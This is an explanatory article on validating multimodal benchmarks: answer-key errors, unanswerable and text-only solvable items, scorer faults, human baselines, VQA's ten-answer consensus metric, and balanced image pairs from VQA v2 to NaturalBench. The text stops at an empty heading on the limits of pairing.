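# How multimodal language-model benchmarks are validated: double annotation, answerability checks and human baselines

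## What a benchmark item is and how it can fail

A vision-language model is an AI model that takes images and text as input and answers in text. A user might give it a photograph, a scanned invoice or a graph and ask a question about it. Researchers measure and compare these models using benchmarks, which are fixed collections of questions about images, each with a reference answer. A model's score is usually its accuracy, the share of questions on which its answer matches the reference answer. Developers quote these scores when they release a model, and researchers cite them as evidence of progress.

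According to *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of language-model benchmarks, builders write questions by hand, copy them from exams, take them from older benchmarks or generate them with a language model. Bad questions get in by every one of these routes. Validation means finding them and establishing what the scores can support. The *Assessment Glossary* of the National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME), a professional body for testing, defines validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support a specific interpretation of test scores. Under that definition, each interpretation of a benchmark's scores, such as "this model understands charts", needs its own validation.

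### The parts of an item

Testing organisations call one unit of a test an item. In ETS's *Glossary of Standardized Testing Terms*, from the organisation behind the GRE and TOEFL exams, the word covers the question, any material that comes with it, and the answer choices or scoring rules. Here is an invented item for a vision-language model:

- Image: a bar chart of the books a town library lent each month from January to June. A number stands above each bar: 310, 280, 500, 520, 390, 340.
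- Question: In which month did the library lend the most books?
- Options: (A) February, (B) March, (C) April, (D) June.
- Key: C.
- Scoring rule: one point if the model chooses the letter C, otherwise zero.

The key is the answer that the benchmark counts as correct; papers also call it the gold label or the ground truth. College Board's *Latin Tutorial*, a guide to exam terminology, also uses the term "key" and calls the incorrect options distracters. Question writers often base distracters on common mistakes. March is an example here, because its bar is almost as tall as April's and a model that judges the heights roughly may pick it. The scoring rule is as much a part of the item as the picture is, though it is easy to forget because it is often only a few lines of code.

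With *n* items, accuracy is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{1}\big[r(a_i)=k_i\big]$$

where $a_i$ is the text the model produced for item *i*, $r(a_i)$ is the answer that the scoring rule extracts from that text, and $k_i$ is the key. The bracket counts 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The formula contains no term for the image and none for the truth. It counts matches, and an item fails when a match and a correct reading of the picture come apart, or when the match no longer distinguishes one model from another.

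### Four ways to spoil the item

Suppose the person who entered the library item typed B as the key instead of C. A model that reads the chart correctly answers C and gets no credit, while a model that confuses the two tall bars answers B and gets the point. A wrong key thus reverses the item's discrimination, the testing term for its power to separate strong test takers from weak ones. The problem gets worse as models improve, because better chart readers lose the point more reliably.

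An item can fail even when its answer key is correct. Cropping the image to show only January and February removes the evidence needed to answer the question. Shrinking it until the numbers blur and the two tall bars look level keeps the evidence but makes it unreadable. Even with a sharp image, an item is ambiguous if it has more than one defensible answer, as when the chart shows two libraries, one with its peak in March and the other in April, but the question asks about "the library". An item is answerable when its image and question together determine one correct answer, or one set of equivalent answers. *ASTERISM* (2026), a benchmark of questions about several images, applies much the same standard and leaves out items for which two or more answers are defensible or none follows from the inputs.

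An unanswerable item still has a key, because somebody had to fill in the field. Its effect is to pull scores towards what guessing would earn, and strong models lose most. On the two-library chart a model that reads everything correctly still has to guess which library the builder had in mind. A model that replies that the question is unclear gets zero, although no better reply exists. A model that was guessing anyway loses nothing. (Some benchmarks ask such questions on purpose and make "cannot tell" the key. Those items are answerable, since one reply is right.)

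A question that can be answered without the image can inflate a model's score. For example, a chart might show monthly ticket sales at an open-air swimming pool in Sweden, with a question asking which month had the most and offering January, February, March and June. The key is right, the chart is legible and a proofreader would pass the item, but a model can choose June without the chart. *MMGist* (Yuan, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) traces such items to two sources: wording or options that leave only one plausible answer, and facts that the model already learned from text. *DatBench* (DatologyAI team, 2026) gives examples from published benchmarks. A model can say how many stages a mosquito's development has if it knows some biology, guess that a toilet is white, and use arithmetic to count how often the digit 2 occurs in the numbers from 1 to 30. The options can also give away the answer,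 as in an example from *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?* (2026), where a question asks the colour of a sidewalk and the list of colours already points to the likely one.

Items with several images can have a partial version of this fault, where one image is enough to answer the question. *ASTERISM* excludes, for example, an item that shows Marina Bay Sands and the Merlion, because either landmark alone gives the answer, Singapore.

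Text-only solvable items (items that a model can answer correctly without the image) also inflate scores unevenly. Most vision-language models attach an image-processing part to a language model, and those whose language model has more knowledge gain most from such items. They may then rank above models that process images better. The main criticism in *DatBench* is that the language part's contribution to scores hides improvements in the visual part.

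The last way the item can fail is by being too easy, as it would be if it asked "Which month does the first bar stand for?" If every current model gets this right, the item adds the same amount to every score and doesn't help show which model is better. On a benchmark full of such items, all models score within a narrow band near the top. Yuan and colleagues call an item saturated when models of very different strength solve it consistently, with an average accuracy above 90%. The item still has a correct answer key and requires the image, and it may have been useful for comparing weaker models.

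### A scorer that misreads a right answer

If a model answers the sound library item with "April, with 520 loans", the reply is correct but contains no option letter. Degtiarev, Gromova and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs*, describe a typical rule for finding the letter. It accepts a bare letter, a letter followed by a delimiter at the start of the reply, or a letter after the word "answer" or "option". The reply about April fits none of these. Degtiarev and colleagues treat such replies as abstentions when they compare models' votes, but a scorer could instead mark them wrong. A looser rule that takes the first capital letter would read "April" as option A, which is February.

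Questions without answer options are more prone to grading errors. If a question asks how many books the library lent in April and the key is 520, "520 books" and "five hundred and twenty" are both right, but neither matches the key character for character. *What Does Your Short-Answer VQA Score Actually Measure?* (Ye, Niu and colleagues, 2026) opens with a model that identifies the airline on a jet as "Air France" and gets no credit because the key is "Airfrance". *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) lists improper grading, ambiguous wording and wrong keys among the reasons a question can be invalid. A score on questions without options therefore depends on both whether the answer is right and whether it has the form the scorer expects.

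Builders can loosen the rule, but wrong answers may then be marked correct. ChartQA, a benchmark of questions about charts, accepts numbers within 5% of the answer key. For April, the accepted range is 494 to 546, so a model that read the March bar by mistake and answered 500 would also get the point.

A scorer that rejects correct answers can produce the same scores as a wrong answer key, because in both cases capable models fail the item together. Someone has to read the models' replies to tell the two faults apart, which is why Truong and colleagues describe grading faults as the kind that takes more work to find. A reviewer who checks only the question and the key will miss a grading fault.

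### Chance, text alone and people

An accuracy of 60% means little unless we know what guessing, a model without the images, and people would each score.

Chance level is the accuracy expected from random guessing. With *N* options it is 1/*N*, so 25% for the library item. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) draws on benchmarks with two to five options, whose chance levels run from 50% down to 20%. A score of 60% is close to chance with two options but three times chance with five. Some exams use what ETS calls formula scoring, which deducts a fraction of a point for each wrong answer so that random guessing gains nothing on average. With four options the fraction is one third, since ¼ × 1 − ¾ × ⅓ = 0. Benchmarks usually just count right answers. For some questions, the DatologyAI team uses a stricter method called circular evaluation. The model gets the same question once for each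 rotation of the options and earns the point only if it is right every time. With four options, a model that guesses at random each time has a 1 in 256 chance of earning the point (¼ to the fourth power).

Text-only accuracy, also called blind accuracy, is a model's accuracy when it gets the question and the options but no image. Degtiarev and colleagues remove the image from the prompt, while *ASTERISM* replaces each image with a grey one. If text-only accuracy is well above chance across a benchmark, many of its items can be answered without the image. The figure is harder to interpret for a single item, because a right answer without the image may be a lucky guess, and equal accuracy with and without the image may mean that the model was wrong both times. Some models also decline to answer when they get no image, which lowers text-only accuracy without making the items any better.

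A human baseline is the accuracy that a stated group of people reaches on the items under stated conditions. Radiologists and office workers will not do equally well on X-rays, and both groups will do better after a minute than after a glimpse. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a demanding baseline in which a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education does the same tasks as the AI system, with the same instructions, response format and access to tools. A human ceiling, by contrast, is the best result people could attain on the benchmark. Kang and colleagues say that even their best viewing condition does not show this ceiling, since participants could not zoom in or look for an unlimited time.

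Several checks depend on the model pool, the set of models whose answers builders use to filter or audit items. An item is called text-only solvable if models in the pool can solve it without its image, and saturated if it is too easy for them. A stronger pool, such as one of next year's models, would catch more such items. If *M* models guess at random on an item with *N* options, the probability that at least one of them is right is 1 − (1 − 1/*N*)<sup>*M*</sup>, or about 94% for ten models and four options. If only one model in the pool answers a multiple-choice item correctly without its image, that is therefore almost no evidence against the item, and builders need a stricter criterion.

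### Which check is meant to catch which fault

| Fault | Check | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong key | Double annotation | Two people answer or judge the item independently. Where they differ, a further person settles the matter (adjudication). |
| No determinable answer | Answerability check | Annotators confirm that the image and question lead to one answer, and flag what is missing, illegible or ambiguous. |
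| Answer available without the image | Text-only test | Builders run a model pool without the images and drop or rewrite items that too many models solve. |
| Every model solves it | Saturation filter | Builders run a pool of weak and strong models with the images and drop items that nearly all of them solve. |
| Scorer misreads a right answer | Scorer validation | People read a sample of rejected replies and compare their verdicts with the scorer's. |

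A human baseline can help detect several of the failures in the table. If careful people who can see the chart keep getting the library question wrong, the most likely cause is a fault in the answer key, the image or the wording. Many builders collect human scores just to show that people can solve the task at all. When two annotators work on every item, builders can also report how often the annotators agree, corrected for chance.

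None of the checks is reliable on its own. Two annotators can share a misunderstanding. Models can too, so when a whole pool agrees on an answer other than the key, Degtiarev and colleagues treat the item only as a candidate for human review. Good models appear to fail items with wrong keys, so these items usually survive both the text-only test and the saturation filter, and they make up a larger share of the benchmark once the easy items are gone. A builder who filters for difficulty and never re-checks the keys can end up with a benchmark that looks harder but is less trustworthy. Yuan and colleagues search for defective items last, among those that remain after the other two filters.

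Even when a benchmark reports the results of all these checks, its scores support an inference only together with further assumptions. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) write this in *The Benchmarking Epistemology* as M ∧ A → I, where M is the measurement, A the assumptions and I the inference. More ambitious inferences need more assumptions. Using a score on a thousand chart questions to predict the score on more questions of the same sort requires items that the model did not train on, a fair sample and enough items. Extending the prediction to other chart benchmarks also requires evidence that performance holds up when the charts and questions change. The claim that a model can read charts requires still more, including an argument that these questions represent chart reading.

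Wrong keys, unanswerable items and scorers that misread answers make the score M an inaccurate count of right answers. Items that can be solved from the text alone don't affect the count, but they undermine the claim about chart reading, since a model may answer them correctly without using the charts.

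## Ten answers per question and the first human scores, 2014 to 2016

The first builders of visual question datasets took the correct answer to each question from one person, and found that a second person often gave a different answer. In *A Multi-World Approach to Question Answering about Real-World Scenes*, Malinowski and Fritz (2014) introduced DAQUAR, a dataset of 12,468 questions about 1,449 photographs of rooms. Five people at their institute wrote the questions and answers, and each writer's answer was treated as correct. An answer had to be a basic colour, a number, an object from a list of 894 categories, or a set of these.

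Malinowski and Fritz then had other people answer the same questions. Their answers matched the answer key 50.20% of the time on the full version and 60.27% on a smaller version with only 37 object categories. The best program at the time scored 7.86% on the full version. The two researchers called the human figures a "practical upper bound" for any question-answering program.

Annotators can give different answers without any of them being wrong. In DAQUAR's rooms, "night stand", "stool" and "cabinet" sometimes name the same object, annotators name colours differently, and "left of the table" depends on whose viewpoint counts. Malinowski and Fritz (2014), in *Towards a Visual Turing Challenge*, attributed this ambiguity to the task, not to mistakes by the annotators. They proposed replacing the single true answer with "social consensus", which meant collecting several people's answers and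 scoring a model by how well it agrees with them.

### Scoring against several people

DAQUAR already had a softer score than exact matching. It gave partial credit based on how close two words were in a taxonomy, so "carton" for "box" scored 0.94. Its inventors considered an answer precise if it scored about 0.9. But opposites are also close together in a taxonomy. Kafle and Kanan (2016) point out in *Visual Question Answering*, a review of the field, that "black" for "white" scores 0.91.

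Asking more people avoids having to decide which words are close enough. Malinowski, Rohrbach and Fritz (2016), in *Ask Your Neurons*, extended the test questions to about five answers each, from five annotators whose English they had tested, and called the result DAQUAR-Consensus. They proposed two scores. With exact matching, for *N* questions and *K* human answers $t_{ik}$ to question *i*, the scores for a model's answers $a_i$ are

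$$\text{Average Consensus}=\frac{1}{NK}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbb{1}[a_i=t_{ik}]\qquad \text{Min Consensus}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_{k}\,\mathbb{1}[a_i=t_{ik}]$$

Average Consensus is the share of people who gave the model's answer. Min Consensus takes a maximum, despite its name: one person in agreement is enough for full credit. (The published versions can also use the taxonomy score in place of the exact match.)

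When Malinowski and colleagues scored DAQUAR's human answers against the new ones, people reached 36.78% on Average Consensus and 60.50% on Min Consensus. That 24-point difference comes only from the scoring rule, so a human score on DAQUAR is meaningful only if the rule is specified. Models also did better where people agreed. One of their models scored 29.62% on questions with full agreement and 9.13% on those where no two people agreed. Some of that gap may arise because people also agree more on easier questions.

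### How the VQA builders collected ten answers

The VQA (Visual Question Answering) dataset applied the same idea at a much larger scale. Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015) used 204,721 photographs of everyday scenes and 50,000 clip-art scenes, and hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks.

Three workers wrote one question each for every image. The instructions asked them to stump a "smart robot" with a question that anyone could easily answer while looking at the scene. The builders had also tried asking for questions that would stump a toddler or an alien, but the robot version produced the most interesting ones. Each worker saw the questions others had written for the image, which kept the questions varied.

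Ten workers other than the person who wrote the question then answered it. They had to answer in a brief phrase and give facts rather than opinions. About 89% of the answers for photographs were a single word. Each worker also said whether they thought their answer was correct, choosing "no", "maybe" or "yes".

Before comparing a model's answer with the human ones, the scoring code processes both in the same way to remove differences that don't affect meaning. According to VQA's *Results Format Overview*, it puts everything in lower case, turns number words into digits, drops "a", "an" and "the", restores missing apostrophes and replaces most other punctuation with spaces. It keeps apostrophes because removing the one in "girl's" would make it a plural, and colons because they occur in times. The code still counts singulars and plurals as different answers, as it does synonyms and spacing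 variants such as "Air France" and "Airfrance". Agrawal and colleagues rejected softer matching by word vectors because it tends to group words that must be kept apart, such as "left" and "right".

The confidence ratings do not affect the score. People agreed more when they were more confident, but their answers could differ even when all ten were sure, for instance when some wrote "happy" and others "joyful". The builders also trained a model only on the confident answers, and it scored about one point lower.

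### The three-person rule

Agrawal and colleagues expected that several answers to a question could be right. Their own example is an object that people might call "white", "tan" or "off-white". They scored an answer by how many of the ten people had given it:

$$\text{accuracy}=\min\left(\frac{\text{number of people who gave that answer}}{3},\,1\right)$$

An answer gets full credit if at least three of the ten people gave it, two thirds if two did and one third if one did. Suppose six people answer "white", three "off-white" and one "tan". "White" scores min(6/3, 1) = 1, "off-white" scores min(3/3, 1) = 1, and "tan" scores 1/3. "Cream" scores 0, even if it looks reasonable, because none of the ten wrote it.

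The official code also leaves out each of the ten people in turn, scores the model's answer against the remaining nine answers, and averages the ten results. Three people answered "off-white", so seven of the ten sets contain all three of those answers and give 1, while the other three sets contain two and give 2/3. The average is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 2/3 = 0.9. The table compares the rules on this question, with the consensus scores applied to all ten answers.

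| Model's answer | People who gave it | Average Consensus | Min Consensus | VQA formula | VQA, averaged over sets of nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| white | 6 | 0.6 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| off-white | 3 | 0.3 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| tan | 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.3 |
| cream | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The extra step lets the builders score people and models with the same formula. A person's answer always matches itself, so it is fairer to compare it with only the other nine. Models are therefore scored against nine people too.

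On the same question, each person who said "white" matches five others and gets 1. Each person who said "off-white" matches two others and gets 2/3. The person who said "tan" matches nobody and gets 0. Human accuracy is (6 × 1 + 3 × 2/3 + 0)/10 = 0.8. A model that answers "white" gets 1, so it beats human accuracy on this question just by giving the most common answer.

### What people scored

Agrawal and colleagues reported these accuracies, in per cent:

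| | All | Yes/no | Number | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, photographs | 83.30 | 95.77 | 83.39 | 72.67 |
| People, clip-art scenes | 87.49 | 95.96 | 95.04 | 75.33 |
| Builders' best model, photographs | 58.16 | 80.56 | 36.53 | 43.73 |

"Other" covers questions whose answer is not yes, no or a number, and human scores on them depend heavily on how the question starts. On photographs, people reached 95.59% on questions that began with "what sport", 56.93% on "who", 43.56% on "where" and 21.50% on "why". The low "why" score is a poor measure of whether people understood the picture, because two people can give the same reason in different words, and exact matching counts that as disagreement.

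A second experiment helps separate differences in wording from real disagreement. Three new people answered each of 3,000 questions as multiple choice, with 18 options. These included the most common of the ten human answers, popular answers from the whole dataset, and guesses by people who had not seen the image. Averaged over the three people, accuracy on the "other" questions about photographs was 84.64%, against 69.69% for free answers on the same sample. Accuracy on yes/no questions barely changed. Giving people a list of options therefore recovered about half of the accuracy they had lost on the "other" questions. Some of the remaining loss must come from real disagreement about what the picture shows, or from mistakes.

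### What Kafle and Kanan found wrong with the rule

Kafle and Kanan's objections start with the yes/no questions, which make up about 38% of the questions on photographs. In more than 13% of these, "yes" and "no" were each given by more than three people, so both answers get full credit regardless of which had the majority. For example, four people answered "yes" and six answered "no" to "Would you like to fly in that?" Even when eight people answer "yes" and two answer "no", a model that answers "no" gets 0.67 (0.6 after the averaging step).

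This inflates scores. A program that answers "yes" to every yes/no question scored 71% on VQA, rather than the roughly 50% one would expect. Part of the excess arises because "yes" was the majority answer on 58% of these questions. The other 13 points come from the remaining questions, where "yes" still earned about 0.3 points on average because some people had given that answer. A model must therefore beat 71% on yes/no questions to improve on this program, and the builders' best model scored only about ten points higher.

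The rule inflates the human figure too, and by more. If ten people ignored the picture and tossed a coin for "yes" or "no", each would get full credit when at least three of the other nine coins matched theirs, which happens 91% of the time, and partial credit in most of the remaining cases. Their expected human accuracy would be 96.3%, slightly above the 95.77% that real people achieved. Whenever all ten answers are "yes" or "no", human accuracy on the question is at least 86.7%, however the answers split. The workers were not answering at random, since all ten agreed on 54% of the yes/no questions about photographs, and ten coins do that about once in 500 tries. The accuracy of 95.77% does not show this, because random answers would score about the same.

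A simple repair is to divide by the size of the largest group instead of by three. Jolly, Pezzelle and colleagues proposed this in *The Wisdom of MaSSeS* (2018) as part of a new metric. "White" would still get 1, but "off-white" would drop to 0.5 and "tan" to 0.17. A "no" against eight "yes" answers would get 0.25. The change also removes the fixed number three, which Jolly and colleagues say may not suit a dataset with five or twenty answers per question. It doesn't help with synonyms, which they handled separately by grouping answers with similar word vectors. The three-person rule was still standard when they wrote.

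### Predicting whether a crowd will agree

Collecting ten answers to a question is costly and adds little when everyone gives the same one. Gurari and Grauman (2016), in *Visual Question*, measured how often people agreed on 459,861 questions from the VQA dataset, counting a crowd as agreeing if at least nine of the ten answers were identical. People agreed on about half of the questions. For photographs, the rate was 74% for yes/no questions, 49% for number questions and 35% for the rest.

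They also looked at why people disagreed. Some disagreements arise because the question is ambiguous or asks for an opinion, or because the image is unclear or contains too little evidence. Others arise because people make mistakes or lack the expertise. The rest are only differences in wording, such as synonyms or different levels of detail. The VQA metric treats all of these alike because it only counts matching strings.

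Gurari and Grauman then trained a random forest (a set of decision trees whose predictions are combined) to predict agreement from the image and the question, before anyone had answered. Its inputs were the length of the question, its first two words, and an estimate of how many objects stand out in the image. The forest predicted disagreement better than the confidence score of a model trained to answer the questions, by 12 points of average precision (a measure from 0 to 100 of how well a ranking puts the right cases first). Nearly all of its predictive power came from the wording of the question. Questions that began with "what room" led to agreement and those that began with "why" led to disagreement, while the image helped only with counting.

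Their system buys one answer for every question and five for those where it expects disagreement. It typically captured the same variety of answers with at least 20% less work than choosing at random which questions get the extra answers. A year later, *CrowdVerge* (Gurari and Grauman, 2017) added 1,499 questions that blind people had asked about their own photographs. Only 20% of those reached the nine-out-of-ten standard, which suggests that VQA's agreement rates are partly due to its clear pictures and to questions from people who could see them. The system's saving in this study was 14% to 23%.

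A yes-or-no prediction says nothing about how the answers split. Yang, Grauman and Gurari (2018), in *Visual Question Answer Diversity*, predicted the entropy of the ten answers instead, which is

$$E=-\sum_{j} p_j\log_2 p_j$$

where $p_j$ is the share of people who gave answer *j*. It is 0 when all ten agree and 3.32 when all ten differ. The "white" question comes to about 1.3. On VQA their predictions correlated with the true entropy at 0.63, against 0.46 for the earlier classifier. With the question alone the correlation was 0.62, and with the image alone 0.09.

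If the wording alone predicts much of the disagreement, benchmark builders can find many of the disputed questions before paying for any answers, and reword or drop them. Gurari, Grauman and Yang kept the questions and used their predictions to decide how many answers to buy.

### The crowd as truth and as limit

The design rests on two assumptions. One is that any answer enough people give is correct. This is hard to fault for the colour of a wall, since "off-white" means what people use it to mean. It is much weaker for a count, because the number of objects in a photograph doesn't depend on who is counting. People scored 95.04% on number questions about clip-art scenes and 83.39% on those about photographs, and Gurari and Grauman suspect that the photographs contain more things to count. If so, some of the ten answers are miscounts, and a miscount shared by three people is scored as correct.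 Likewise, if three people out of ten took March's bar for the tallest in the previous section's library chart, "March" would be scored as correct.

The most common answer can also be wrong. Kafle and Kanan give the example "Why would you say this woman is strong?", to which five of the ten people answered "yes". A model that answers "headstand", which fits both the question and the picture, gets a third of a point.

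A model could score well above the 83.3% that people score, contrary to the other assumption, that agreement between people sets the limit for models. Malinowski and Fritz had said this of DAQUAR, and Kafle and Kanan likewise cited the 83.3% alongside the remark that no algorithm can reach 100%. That remark is true, but Gurari and Grauman found that only 5% of the questions about photographs had no answer that three people shared, and only 1% had no answer that two people shared. On those counts, a model that always gave the most common answer to each question would score about 98% under the three-person formula. People score 83.3% because the figure averages over everyone, including those who gave an unusual answer or worded theirs unusually. It measures how well one worker matches nine others, so it is a human baseline in the sense used here, not a human ceiling.

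## Question-only models and balanced image pairs, 2015 to 2018

VQA's builders told workers to write only questions that need the picture. To see how well that had worked, Agrawal and colleagues had three people answer each question without seeing the photograph. They also trained neural networks on the questions and answers alone. These are the accuracies on photographs, in per cent:

| | All | Yes/no | Number | Other |
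|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, question only | 40.81 | 67.60 | 25.77 | 21.22 |
| Network, question only | 50.39 | 78.41 | 34.68 | 30.03 |
| Network, question and photograph | 57.75 | 80.50 | 36.77 | 43.08 |
| People, question and photograph | 83.30 | 95.77 | 83.39 | 72.67 |

(The network scores come from another part of the test set than the 58.16% in the previous section, hence the small difference.)

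Without the photograph, people lost half their accuracy and the network lost about an eighth. The photograph raised the network's accuracy by only two points on yes/no and number questions. On questions that began with "how many", one of the networks did slightly worse with the photograph (40.33%) than without it (43.78%).

The question-only network also outscored people who answered without seeing the images, by almost ten points. Those people could use only what they knew about the world, while the network had also learned which answers were common in this dataset, and the test questions came from the same source.

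### Why the wording gives the answer away

Some answers are so common that a model can do well by repeating them. *Making the V in VQA Matter* (Goyal, Khot and colleagues, 2016) reports that "tennis" is correct for 41% of the questions that start with "What sport is", and "2" for 39% of those that start with "How many". Part of this skew reflects the real world, where most bananas are yellow.

The rest comes from how the builders collected the questions. Workers wrote them while looking at the picture, and people tend to ask about what they see. Hardly anyone asks "Is there a clock tower in the picture?" about a photograph without one. So a program that answers "yes" to every question starting with "Do you see a" scores 87% on those questions without reading the rest of them.

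The same habit can favour "no". For VQA's clip-art scenes, "no" is the correct answer to 98% of questions that start with "are there leaves on". Zhang, Goyal and colleagues (2015) explain in *Yin and Yang* that people thought to ask this only when the trees were bare, even though many more scenes have trees full of leaves.

Making "yes" and "no" equally common across the whole dataset would not fix this. Questions that start with "Is there a clock" could still have the answer "yes" 98% of the time if other questions had a surplus of "no". Goyal and colleagues put the requirement in terms of entropy, the measure of spread from the previous section. Entropy has to be high for the answers given the question, P(A|Q), and not only for the answers overall, P(A). The surest way to achieve this is to ask the same question about two pictures with different answers.

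### Flipping the answer in clip-art

Zhang, Goyal and colleagues made balanced pairs for the yes/no questions about clip-art scenes, choosing clip-art because it is easy to edit. They gave workers a scene and a question and asked them to change the scene as little as possible so that the answer flipped. For "Is a cloud covering the sun?", a worker could drag the sun into open sky. The question still had to make sense, so for "Is the woman sitting on a couch?", a worker could make the woman stand but could not delete her.

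Ten new people then answered the question for each altered scene. The process didn't always produce a pair. For about 6% of the test items, workers could not reverse the answer with the clip-art they had, which included no rain, for example. For another 15%, the most common of the ten answers was not the one the worker who altered the scene had intended.

A model that used only the question scored 78.90% on the original test questions, and the researchers' own model, which also used the scene, scored only slightly higher, at 79.20%. When the researchers gave credit only for answering both scenes of a pair correctly, the question-only model scored 0% and theirs scored 9.84%. Training on the balanced scenes raised their model's score to 34.73%, so some of the failure came from the training data rather than the model's design.

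### How VQA v2 found partners for photographs

Nobody could ask a worker to redraw a photograph in this way. Goyal and colleagues had workers look for a suitable one instead:

1. For each photograph in VQA, software found the 24 most similar photographs in the collection. It compared the internal representations that an image-recognition network, VGGNet, computes for each picture.
2. A worker saw the question, the original answer and these 24 photographs, and picked one for which the question made sense and the answer was different. For "What is the woman doing?", the new photograph had to show a woman. Workers first passed a test on this rule.
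3. If none of the 24 would do, the worker chose "not possible".
4. Ten other workers answered the question for the chosen photograph, and the most common answer became the new one.

Workers chose "not possible" for about 135,000 questions, or 22%. Sometimes the object the question asked about was too small to affect which photographs counted as similar, so none of the 24 contained it. In other cases a different answer was too rare, as with a banana that isn't yellow. Step 4 also failed for about 9% of questions, because the most common new answer was the same as the old one. These figures suggest that roughly seven in ten of the original questions ended up with two photographs and two different answers.

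The result, VQA v2, has about 1.1 million image-question pairs, nearly twice as many as VQA, on the same roughly 200,000 photographs. The entropy of answers within each question type rose by 56% on average.

Goyal and colleagues then tested models that had trained on the old data, and trained the same models again on the new data. Accuracy in per cent:

| Model | Trained on old, tested on old | Trained on old, tested on balanced | Trained and tested on balanced |
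|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 48.21 | 41.40 | 43.01 |
| VQA builders' model | 54.40 | 47.56 | 51.62 |
| HieCoAtt | 57.09 | 50.31 | 54.57 |
| MCB, winner of the 2016 VQA challenge | 60.36 | 54.22 | 59.14 |

Every model's accuracy fell by six or seven points when only the test set changed. The drop was steepest on yes/no questions, where MCB fell from 81.20% to 70.40%. Goyal and colleagues take this as confirmation that the models had been exploiting language patterns. Harder images could also have caused the drop, since each new photograph closely resembles its partner. But they could not affect the model that never saw images, and it lost about as much as the others, which favours the language explanation for most of the drop.

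Part of the recovery in the last column comes from extra training data, since the balanced training set is about twice as large as the old one. When trained on a balanced set of the old size, MCB reached only 56.08%, so about three of its five recovered points came from having more data.

### Why ignoring the image fails on a pair

Take a question with two photographs whose keys are *k* and *k′*, with *k* ≠ *k′*. A model that ignores the image receives the same input both times. If it always gives the same output for the same input, it answers *a* both times, and

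$$\mathbb{1}[a=k]+\mathbb{1}[a=k']\le 1$$

because *a* cannot equal two different keys. Such a model therefore gets at most half of the paired items right, and it never gets both members of a pair.

A question-only model that picks its answers at random can get both items in a balanced pair right by luck. If it answers *k* with probability *p*, it answers *k′* with probability at most 1 − *p*, so it gets the pair right with probability at most *p*(1 − *p*), which is never more than ¼. Its expected accuracy on single items still cannot exceed 50%.

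The argument holds only if each photograph has a single correct answer, but under VQA's three-person rule "yes" and "no" can both earn credit for the same photograph. A model that answers "yes" for both photographs in a pair can therefore score well on each. This is one reason question-only models still scored 67.01% on VQA v2's yes/no questions. The unpaired questions and the pairs with identical answers also help them.

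Scoring by pair is stricter than scoring by question, because a model must answer correctly for both photographs. HieCoAtt, trained on the old data, scored about 50% on the balanced questions but got both photographs right in only 13.5% of pairs, and it gave the same answer to both in 59.9%. After training on balanced data, which included hundreds of thousands of such pairs, it got both right in 17.7% and gave the same answer to both in 49.4%.

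### NaturalBench: two images, two questions

*NaturalBench* (2024) revived the design for modern vision-language models and automated most of the work. It started from captioned photographs and used CLIP and BLIP-2, two models that score how well a caption fits an image, to find pairs whose captions the models mixed up. The photographs in these pairs are usually similar in both content and appearance. Annotators discarded about 800 of 2,000 pairs because one caption fitted both photographs.

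ChatGPT then read the two captions, without the photographs, and wrote two questions. One was meant to have the answer "yes" for the first photograph and "no" for the second, and the other the reverse. Some groups use two-option questions instead of yes/no questions. Two annotators looked at each photograph with each question and chose between the two answers and "Unanswerable". The builders kept an item only if both annotators picked the intended answer, and otherwise asked ChatGPT for a new question, up to three times. This gave 7,600 items in English and 2,400 in Chinese and Hindi.

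Each group has two photographs and two questions, and so four items. Besides ordinary accuracy, the builders report how often a model gets a question right for both photographs, how often it gets both questions right for one photograph, and how often it gets all four items. That last figure is called group accuracy. Scores on the English items, in per cent:

| | Single items | Both photographs | Both questions | Group accuracy |
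|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97.5 | 94.6 | 95.0 | 92.1 |
| OpenAI o3 (added 2025) | 86.1 | 73.4 | 75.0 | 55.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (added 2025) | 83.2 | 67.5 | 68.8 | 47.3 |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 81.6 | 64.4 | 66.4 | 39.6 |
| Random guessing | 50.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 6.3 |

Random guessing gets all four answers in a group right one time in sixteen, or 6.25%. A model that always ignores the photograph scores 0. One version of BLIP-2 had a group accuracy of only 2.1%, as one would expect from a model that often gives the same answer whatever the picture shows.

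Group accuracy also widens the gap between people and models. GPT-4o was 16 points behind people on single items and 52 points behind on groups. Four independent answers that are each right 81.6% of the time would all be right about 44% of the time, so most of the 52-point gap follows from the scoring rule. The larger gap does not mean that GPT-4o misread half of the photographs.

The builders found that much of the trouble was a preference for certain answers, such as "Yes" or option "B". When they shifted the cut-off between the two answers' probabilities for each question, so that GPT-4o had to answer differently for the two photographs, it got both right 94.0% of the time, up from 65.0%. So GPT-4o usually gave "yes" a higher probability for the correct photograph, but it favoured one answer so strongly that it gave that answer for both. The adjusted figure is a diagnosis and not a fair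 score, because the adjustment relies on knowing that the two answers differ.

To check that the pairing worked, the builders trained GPT-3.5 on half of the questions and answers, without images, and tested it on the other half. It scored at chance. On six earlier benchmarks, the same procedure gave scores clearly above chance, sometimes matching those of a model trained with the images. Filtering out questions that language models can solve does not by itself remove patterns that a model can learn from text alone. In MMStar, which was built that way, "yes" is still the correct answer three times as often as "no".

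Researchers still use the design. *Towards Annotation-Free Validation of MLLMs* (2026) converts another benchmark, ConBench, to the same format. *Contamination, Prior, or Evidence?* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a group accuracy of 30.26% for Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model. The researchers used only 585 groups because NaturalBench's released training and test sets share 406 images, and they wanted test photographs that no model had seen in training.

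### Where pairing falls short

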